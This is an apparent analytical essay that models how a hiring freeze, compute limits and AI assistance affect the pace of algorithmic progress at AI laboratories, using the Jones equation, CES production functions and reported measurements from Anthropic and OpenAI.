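The growth rates in the formula are natural logarithms of yearly factors, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If the number of staff stays fixed while compute triples every year, effort grows at two thirds of 1.10, or 0.73, which is a factor of 2.1 a year. Taking a weighted average of the yearly factors instead would give 2.3, which is too high.

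### How the pace of progress responds

With R in place of L, the Jones equation gives the pace of progress as g = R^λ / A^β. When effort grows by 1%, g rises by about λ%. When algorithms improve by 1%, g falls by about β%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Since algorithms improve at the rate g, the two effects combine into:

proportional change in g per year = λ × growth of R − β × g

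The pace is steady when the two terms are equal, so that g is λ/β times the growth rate of effort. A hiring freeze reduces the first term immediately, but g falls only gradually towards its new level. That level depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the speed of the fall depends on how large they are.

As in the Forethought paper, λ here applies to staff and compute together. If staff are a third of spending, a λ of 0.5 gives an exponent on staff alone of 0.17, near the bottom of Forethought's range, and a λ of 1 gives 0.33, close to Forethought's central value.

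### A freeze without added AI help

Suppose that staff, compute and algorithms have each been tripling every year, that staff account for a third of research spending, and that λ and β are both 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues also use threefold growth for all three in their calibration. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, describe that calibration as very loose and a first draft.

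Before the freeze, the two terms cancel. When hiring stops, the growth of effort drops from 1.10 to 0.73, and g begins to fall by about 18% a year (0.5 × 0.73 − 0.5 × 1.10 = −0.18). This decline then slows, because ideas get harder to find more slowly when progress is slower. The table shows the pace at each moment as the factor by which algorithms would improve in a year at that pace.

| What stops growing | λ and β | At the start | After one year | After two years | Long run |
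|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Staff and compute | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Falls towards 1 |
| Staff | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Staff and compute | 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Falls towards 1 |

A short calculation reproduces the one-year figure of 2.6. After a year without hiring, the staff is a third of the size it would have been. The staff's weight is 1/3, so research effort is (1/3)^(1/3), or 69%, of what it would have been. Raising that to the power λ gives 83% of the pace. But algorithms are about 8% less advanced than they would have been, so the next ideas are easier to find, which raises the pace to 87%. The growth rate is then 0.87 × 1.10, or 0.95, and e^0.95 is 2.6.

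If compute also stops growing, the formula for g after t years simplifies to g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t), where g₀ is the starting pace. With β at 0.5 and g₀ at 1.10, g after one year is 1.10 / 1.55, or 0.71, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.0 per year.

A hiring freeze takes effect slowly because the people already at the company keep working. After six months without hiring, the laboratory in the first row is about one week behind where it would have been, and after a year it is about four weeks behind. Even with λ and β at 1, the delay after six months is only about two weeks. If compute also stops growing, the laboratory in the second row is three weeks behind after six months and about two and a half months behind after a year.

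In a takeoff that lasts months, the missing growth in staff therefore matters less than how small the staff is relative to the compute it could use. In the weighted average, 1% more compute always adds two thirds of a percent to research effort, however few people there are to plan the experiments. That is reasonable only while the ratio of compute to staff stays close to today's. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether a shortage of either input would limit the gains from adding more of the other. If so, the weight on staff would rise as compute outgrew it, and the hiring freeze would slow progress more than the table shows.

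### What share of spending goes to staff

The one-third share comes from an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024), which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The estimate covers the cost of training models, which is not quite the same as research spending.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check. In 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Pay, marketing and everything else made up the remaining 42%. The check is rough because much of that compute served customers and many of the employees did no research.

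Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $3 billion a quarter. If each of its 5,300 employees costs $322,000 a quarter, staff cost about $1.7 billion, or 36% of the combined cost of staff and compute. If we assume that half of that pay goes to people who work on AI development, the share falls to 22%. These figures come from different parts of 2026, and stock awards inflate the pay figure. Still, one third looks more like a high estimate than a low one for Anthropic.

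Staff's share of spending makes a moderate difference. If it were a fifth, the pace in the first row of the table would be 2.7 after one year and 2.4 in the long run. If it were half, the pace would be 2.4 after one year and 1.7 in the long run.

Cunningham and colleagues left the share that goes to running AI workers out of their calibration because public data was lacking. Their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from before coding agents became common, but the share could now matter a great deal. If compute for AI workers grew 100-fold in six months, as its share of OpenAI's research compute did, then even with an average weight of only 4%, it would add as much to the growth of effort as tripling the staff every year. Growth that fast can't last long, but it could offset a hiring freeze while it lasts.

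### Whose growth to count

Research staff have probably grown more slowly than whole companies, and a hiring freeze slows progress less when staff had been growing slowly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use yearly growth rates of 0.85 for labour (a factor of 2.3) and 1.3 for compute (a factor of 3.7), and give compute a weight of 0.67. With these values, new staff supply only about 24% of the growth in research effort. If algorithms improve at their rate of 1.1 and β is still 0.5, a freeze would slow algorithmic progress from a factor of 3.0 a year to 2.7 after one year and 2.3 in the long run.

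Ho and Whitfill also warn that counting only a company's own staff and compute leaves out research done elsewhere. A company that stopped hiring could still use ideas from universities and competitors, so a hiring freeze at one company should slow its progress less than a freeze across the whole field would.

The growth of compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The quantity of compute can grow at a different rate from spending, because chips get cheaper and Anthropic pays more per unit for compute it rents at short notice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring growth in effort as growth in total research spending minus growth in prices. But no existing price index fits a business in which chip prices fall quickly while wages don't.

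### How fast algorithms have been improving

The threefold yearly improvement in the illustration comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Newer estimates differ widely. Researchers usually produce them by measuring how much models have improved and subtracting the part that extra training compute can explain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this method to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. They estimated an improvement of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. They used only two families of models to estimate what compute alone contributes.

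*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and found a rate of about 9 times a year among leading models, with estimates from 3 to 40. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho stresses that the evidence is weak, because companies rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks don't stay useful for long, and hardly any public data exist on the later stages of training. One of his papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could have made its growth rate up to nine times too high.

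*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about threefold of this to better algorithms. These figures measure the cost of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the threefold figure alongside Epoch AI's threefold estimate for training and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement among these three figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they don't all describe the same quantity.

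MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. Once one company has reached that level, others can train on its model's answers, which saves them a lot of compute but doesn't help the leader go further. The 60× figure is therefore a poor input for a calculation about a leading company.

The next table repeats the hiring freeze with different starting paces. As before, staff and compute had been tripling every year before the freeze, staff are a third of spending, and λ is 0.5. β is set to make the pace before the freeze steady. Cunningham and colleagues take the lowest estimate from work by Gundlach and colleagues on pretraining at the largest scale.

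| Source of estimate | Before the freeze | After one year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

In every row, the hiring freeze lowers the growth rate g by 13% after one year and by a third in the long run, regardless of how fast algorithms are estimated to improve. A higher estimate implies higher returns to research, λ/β, which rise from about 0.8 in the first row to 2.1 in the last.

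### Progress that comes from bigger training runs

Some measured algorithmic progress may not depend on new research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new model designs at several small scales. They found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows with training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that when an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, a company that keeps the same algorithm and buys more compute will appear to be discovering new ones every year.

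This would make a hiring freeze slow progress less and a compute freeze slow it more. Suppose half of the growth rate of 1.10 came from larger training runs and half from research. After a year without hiring, the pace would be 2.8 instead of 2.6. But if compute stopped growing as well, the pace would immediately fall from 3.0 to 1.7, and after a year it would be 1.4 instead of 2.0.

The figure of one half is only an assumption, and the evidence for the effect also has weaknesses. The experiments used at most 10^18 arithmetic operations, and the paper extrapolates the results to training runs 100,000 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, laboratories might look for methods that improve runs of the same size.

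### When growth is no longer steady

The calculation assumes that the pace was steady before the freeze, but recent progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measures how well the company's base models predict text from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply. He also mentions a concern that the pattern could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI attributes the jump mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. If research takes years to pay off, the effect of a hiring freeze would appear even later than the equation implies.

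METR's investigation of Anthropic found faster progress across all stages of training. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought most of the acceleration came from AI help. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the finding concerns well-specified tasks and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

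A rough calculation suggests that algorithms could be improving much faster than the steady threefold a year in the illustration. Suppose the speed at which scores rise is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of algorithms and training compute, measured in natural logs. If algorithms were improving threefold a year (a rate of 1.1) and training compute was growing 4.5-fold (1.5), the rates added up to 2.6. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, the rate for algorithms would have to rise to about 3.4, or about 30-fold a year. At the low end of METR's interval, algorithms would have to improve about 11-fold a year.

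When λ equals β, research effort would have to grow 30-fold a year to keep up a 30-fold pace. Tripling the staff every year would supply only about a tenth of that growth rate. AI help and compute would have to supply nearly all of the rest, whether or not the company kept hiring.

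## Combining a fixed staff with limited compute

The hiring-freeze calculation gave staff the same weight in research effort regardless of how many chips each researcher had. One of the two standard formulas for combining labour and experiment compute makes this assumption, which implies that more chips always help. In the other formula, extra chips can add almost nothing when there are too few people, as can extra people when there are too few chips. The choice of formula makes a modest difference to estimates for a laboratory that stops hiring for a year, but a very large difference if AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold.

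### Cobb-Douglas and CES

The simpler formula is called Cobb-Douglas, after the two scholars who popularized it in the 1920s:

research output = K^α · (L^λ)^(1−α)

Research output means the pace of algorithmic progress before ideas get harder to find. K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, both as multiples of today's amounts, so today's output is 1. α (alpha) is the weight on compute, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. Adding 1% more compute always raises output by about α%, and a large enough staff could reach any level of output with today's chips.

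Even so, with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, the returns to research in this formula fall to a third of their usual value if AI workers multiply while compute stays fixed. All of their central estimates then fall below 1, the level above which a fully automated loop would speed up.

The second formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research output = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

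Economists usually describe how easily one input can replace another by σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. In the formula, ρ (rho) is (σ−1)/σ. Suppose λ is 1 and chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants the most research for its money will then use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and either input can largely replace the other. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the scarcer input caps the amount of research. At σ = 0, the two can't replace each other at all, as in the queue example, where the lower of the staff and chip limits set the number of experiments.

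Output has a ceiling because L is raised to a negative power, so the labour term approaches zero as L grows. Output then approaches α^(1/ρ) · K, which is twice today's output when α is 0.5 and ρ is −1.

### What more or fewer people could do with the same chips

The table is an illustration with equal weights, λ = 0.5 and fixed compute. The value −0.155 comes from a published takeoff model.

| Staff compared with today | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.155 (σ = 0.87) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
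|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Ten times | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| A million times | 32 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 87 | 2 |

The calculation of the 1.5 in the last column starts by raising 10 to the power 0.5, which gives 3.16 units of effective labour. Raising this to the power −1 gives 0.316. The average of 0.316 and 1 (for the unchanged compute) is 0.658, and raising that to the power −1 gives 1.5.

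The columns have similar values for staff sizes between a tenth of today's and ten times today's, so a company that has only seen changes of this size would struggle to tell which formula describes it. At ρ = −0.155, the ceiling is 87, and even a million times today's staff would reach only 13.

The ceiling depends on the weight given to staff and on where λ is applied, so a value of ρ copied from one model into another can imply a very different limit. If staff had a weight of one third, as in the hiring-freeze calculation, the ceiling at ρ = −0.155 would drop from 87 to 14. If λ applied to labour and compute together instead of labour alone, it would drop from 87 to about 9.

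Sometimes σ describes how research tasks combine, rather than the role of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a σ below 1 to combine research tasks, some of which only people can do, and leaves a full treatment of compute to later work. Its σ measures how far the remaining human tasks hold back the automated ones.

A fixed staff limits the value of compute in the same way, because past a certain point the researchers can't think of enough good uses for it. With today's staff, ten times the compute would give 2.9 times the output at ρ = −0.155 and 1.8 times at ρ = −1. These gains are larger than those from ten times the staff because λ doesn't reduce them, but the ceilings are again 87 and 2 times today's output.

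This lets us check the earlier hiring-freeze calculation. As before, staff have a weight of one third and compute triples every year. We apply λ only after combining the two inputs. After a year without hiring, research effort is 2.1 times its starting level with Cobb-Douglas, 2.0 times at ρ = −0.155 and 1.8 times at ρ = −1. With hiring, it would have been 3 times. After two years, the effective weight on staff has risen from 33% to 41% at ρ = −0.155, but to 82% at ρ = −1. At ρ = −1, 1% more compute then adds only 0.18% to research effort, and effort stays below three times its starting level until hiring resumes. The earlier results are therefore about right if ρ is near zero, but too optimistic if it is near −1.

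### Estimating σ from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gave the first estimate of σ for AI research. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how companies responded should show how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to pay and companies used ten times as much of it per employee, σ would be 1; if they used no more per employee than before, σ would be 0.

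The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's database, compute prices from the cost of renting chips, and headcounts from the data company PitchBook. Average pay comes from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early accounts for some years, and for the rest Whitfill and Wu relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports.

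They fitted two versions of the CES formula. The baseline combines labour with the amount of research compute. The alternative replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments large enough to be informative about the biggest models:

near-frontier experiments = x · research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for what a laboratory can learn from smaller experiments. A laboratory with as much compute for research as for training can run one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 of them. Bigger final training runs reduce the number of experiments. Better algorithms don't increase that number, because they make the experiments and the final run more efficient by the same proportion.

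The two versions lead to opposite conclusions. In the baseline, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute can easily replace each other. In the alternative, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour would be useless without more near-frontier experiments.

This is because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies responded to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments.

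Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ for labour and compute | σ for labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

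The baseline is less robust than they suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. If compute prices are calculated the other way, σ drops below 1 and ρ is about −0.12. That is close to the −0.155 in the illustration and implies a ceiling, although a distant one.

The biggest weakness of Whitfill and Wu's analysis is that nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research. They took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, which a news report put at 1 to 3, and applied it to every company and year. But Epoch AI estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs that year, which would make the ratio closer to 9 to 1.

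If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would be unchanged. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. Assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second estimate is meant to measure how companies responded when those experiments became more expensive. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the very close fit is partly a result of how the regression was set up.

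The headcounts include staff who do no research, and the formula treats all researchers as equally fast and skilled. Pay and compute per employee could also have risen together for another reason, such as researchers becoming more productive. The correction based on local wages in the last row is meant to address this, and it makes little difference.

Neither version is clearly better. The baseline uses better data, but if it were the right model, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have moved σ from 2.58 to about zero. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

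### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

People who expect compute to limit automated AI research argue that machine learning is an experimental science. AI workers could design more efficient experiments, but once the experiments were as efficient as possible, further progress would depend on running more of them. If the experiments also had to grow with the largest models, the same chips could run fewer of them each year.

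Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this view some support. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach the best level they compared. Most changes to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested, so small experiments would have been enough to find them. But the changes they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, a small part of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

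However, an idea that pays off mainly in large models may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining. The transformer was among those that needed less compute. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although testing them could still require many chips for a short time.

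For the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount they needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so published experiments have grown more slowly than the models they are meant to improve. This is evidence against a strict version of the compute argument, in which experiments must keep pace with the largest models.

Barnett's figures understate how much compute research takes, since they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and most later tests at large scale. They also omit methods that companies kept secret and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economize, so they might have made the same discoveries with less.

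History provides another argument against a low ceiling. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold between 2012 and 2025, while the number of researchers working on leading models grew a few thousandfold. If the two inputs have equal weights today and ρ is −0.4, the CES formula (without λ) implies that researchers had a weight of less than 2% in 2012, so hiring more of them would have been nearly useless. That is hard to believe, because small teams made major advances in that period. At ρ = −0.155, their weight in 2012 would have been about 17%, which is more plausible.

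This argument works against a ceiling set by the amount of compute, but not against one set by the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has changed much less, because training runs grew along with compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the number the world could run fell significantly over ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. It argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were the limit, and it didn't. But a single company may not have seen this fall, because if it uses 100 times as much compute for its final run and 100 times as much for experiments, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

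The same essay questions how well evidence from other industries applies to AI. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply that unlimited labour could speed up progress by a factor of between about 2 and 100. One study of American factories found a σ of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. But in such studies, labour usually changes by about a factor of two relative to capital, whereas automated research could change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around the input they have most of. AI workers might reorganize research in days or weeks.

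Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not of faster or more skilled ones. The essay cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Better researchers would learn more from the same chips, whereas a furniture factory has no equivalent way to get more out of its machines. A company short of chips could also focus on improvements that need few large experiments.

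Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would slow an automated loop only slightly until AI had increased research labour by several orders of magnitude. This estimate is a judgement, based partly on the view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which is close to what sceptics dispute. Forethought also allows that the limit could come much sooner.

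In their 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, including a shortage of experiments. The evidence best supports a modestly negative ρ. Values near −1 are hard to reconcile with the history of compute unless near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but many of the innovations Barnett examined came from much smaller experiments.

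### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

Researchers who run experiments may have a better sense of how much compute limits them. In its 2024 interviews, Forethought asked the five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each person at their company, giving the company 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on additional chips.

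The interviewees first estimated how much faster they could have completed a large project they had worked on, and then how long it would take to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress. The last column gives their views on running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible. Its figures apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | Gain from smaller experiments |
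|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 30 in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than the 1.5 to 2 times from having no bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | Massive |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 years | 15% to 20% |

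Forethought summarizes the answers as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up in progress, although the first researcher estimated only a 1.5-fold speed-up for three years' worth of progress. All five speed-ups are much smaller than a 900-fold increase in labour.

Their answers can be compared with the two formulas. At λ = 0.5, 30 copies working at 30 times the speed supply about 164 times the labour (30 × 30^0.5). With equal weights and fixed compute, research output would be 13 times as high with Cobb-Douglas, 8 times as high at ρ = −0.155, 4 times at ρ = −0.4 and 2 times at ρ = −1. The interviews are consistent with any of these results. The comparison is rough, because compute kept growing in the scenario and ideas would get harder to find over the longer periods.

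The interviewees disagreed most about how far better decisions could make up for scarce compute. The third researcher thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a whole project 10- to 100-fold, while the fourth thought it hardly mattered. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as the noisy results allow. Another thought that AI workers might remove the communication problems that slow down large companies. They also disagreed about the longer term. The fourth researcher expected the speed-up to shrink from 10 times over the first three years' worth of progress to about 3 times over ten years' worth, but the first and fifth expected it to grow.

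Five people are too few for a reliable average. Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They were also guessing about a situation none of them had experienced.

### How laboratories could measure it

Laboratories could replace some of this guesswork with experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, using AI workers because human labour is expensive. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

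Labour and compute are complements if the gain from doubling both is larger than the two separate gains multiplied together. But doubling is too small a change to show where the ceiling is. With equal weights, doubling compute alone would multiply output by 1.41 with Cobb-Douglas, 1.40 at ρ = −0.155 and 1.33 at ρ = −1, and no manager could reliably tell these gains apart.

AI workers make it practical for experiments to vary labour much more. If some teams received a hundred times the usual labour but the same compute, λ = 0.5 would imply 3.2 times the output with Cobb-Douglas, 2.9 times at ρ = −0.155 and 1.8 times at ρ = −1. A well-run experiment could rule out the low ceiling on output, but would probably still not show whether a much higher one exists.

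## Measuring how far AI help stretches a fixed staff

AI can help a laboratory do more research without hiring, but the work that AI can't do limits the gain. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes people as long as before, the same staff can finish at most ten times as many projects. If AI does only half the work, they can finish at most twice as many.

Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. When AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is:

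speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If an AI did 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people do, the work as a whole would go 9.2 times as fast. Infinite speed would raise that only to 10, but having the AI do 99% of the work at 100 times human speed would raise it to 50.

### Moving people to the remaining work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. A laboratory could instead use the time AI saves to do more of the human tasks, such as checking results more carefully. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation) allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

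Jones measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), which plays the same role for research tasks as ρ does for labour and compute in the CES formula. At θ = −1, doing one task infinitely well helps only a little if the others don't improve. In 2019, he and a colleague estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1.

His example is a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. As AI takes over human tasks, the laboratory moves money to the remaining tasks, partly by hiring more people to do them. A laboratory with a fixed staff can reassign its people but can't hire. The last column of the table illustrates this case by adapting his calculation. All the figures are upper limits, calculated as if machines were infinitely productive at every task they do.

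| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with a fixed budget | Speed-up with a fixed staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 150 times |

When AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, a tenth are left, and each gets ten times as many people. The remaining tasks therefore delay research a hundredth as much as all the human tasks did before. The human tasks originally accounted for two thirds of the total delay, so the speed-up is 1 / (2/3 × 1/100), or 150.

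This limit is far above the ten in Amdahl's law, but it depends on ten times as many people getting ten times as much done on the remaining tasks, which is doubtful for a task like choosing a research direction. If the reassigned people added nothing, the limit would be 15. The calculation also treats every machine as infinitely productive, and in AI research the machines include the chips that run experiments. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones, Jones's limit drops from 2.25 to 1.44.

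### The work that still needs people

The work left to people at AI laboratories is mainly choosing directions, reviewing what AI produces and deciding what to do with the results. OpenAI sorted its agents' output from January to August 2026 by type of research work. Every type grew, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

Reviewing is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. AI can do some of the checking. The company found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Employees also have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

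Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when researchers working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed their own next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the person had done. The best model's suggestion was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the person's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

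OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), pretraining staff credited people with all the core ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

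Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare insights. If so, a shortage of good ideas may slow research less than it seems to. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

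### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. The amount merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

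Some of this code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But without AI, the company would be very unlikely to have assigned someone to this for four years, so the fixes didn't save four years of research labour.

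Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. In February 2026, researchers' median answer was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In March, 130 employees from across the research teams answered the same kind of question about Claude Mythos Preview, and their median answer was about four times as productive. Anthropic asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes. It still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

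Todd also doubts the figure of 4, because a METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt complained in April that Anthropic hadn't published the survey question, and guessed that well-informed employees would put the serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

In the April system card for Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic wrote that AI help was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Labour could still have become much faster, because progress also depends on compute. But the company added that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be 40-fold if it observed a fourfold gain. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this and thought that people working about five times as fast would be enough to double the pace.

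The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published around the end of September 2026, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, who treats it as an estimate for progress as a whole. This is a more useful measure than Claude's share of Anthropic's code that month, which doesn't show how much faster research went.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, gives a median of $2,400 a day for October. Infobae adds that the top tenth used $23,000 and that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

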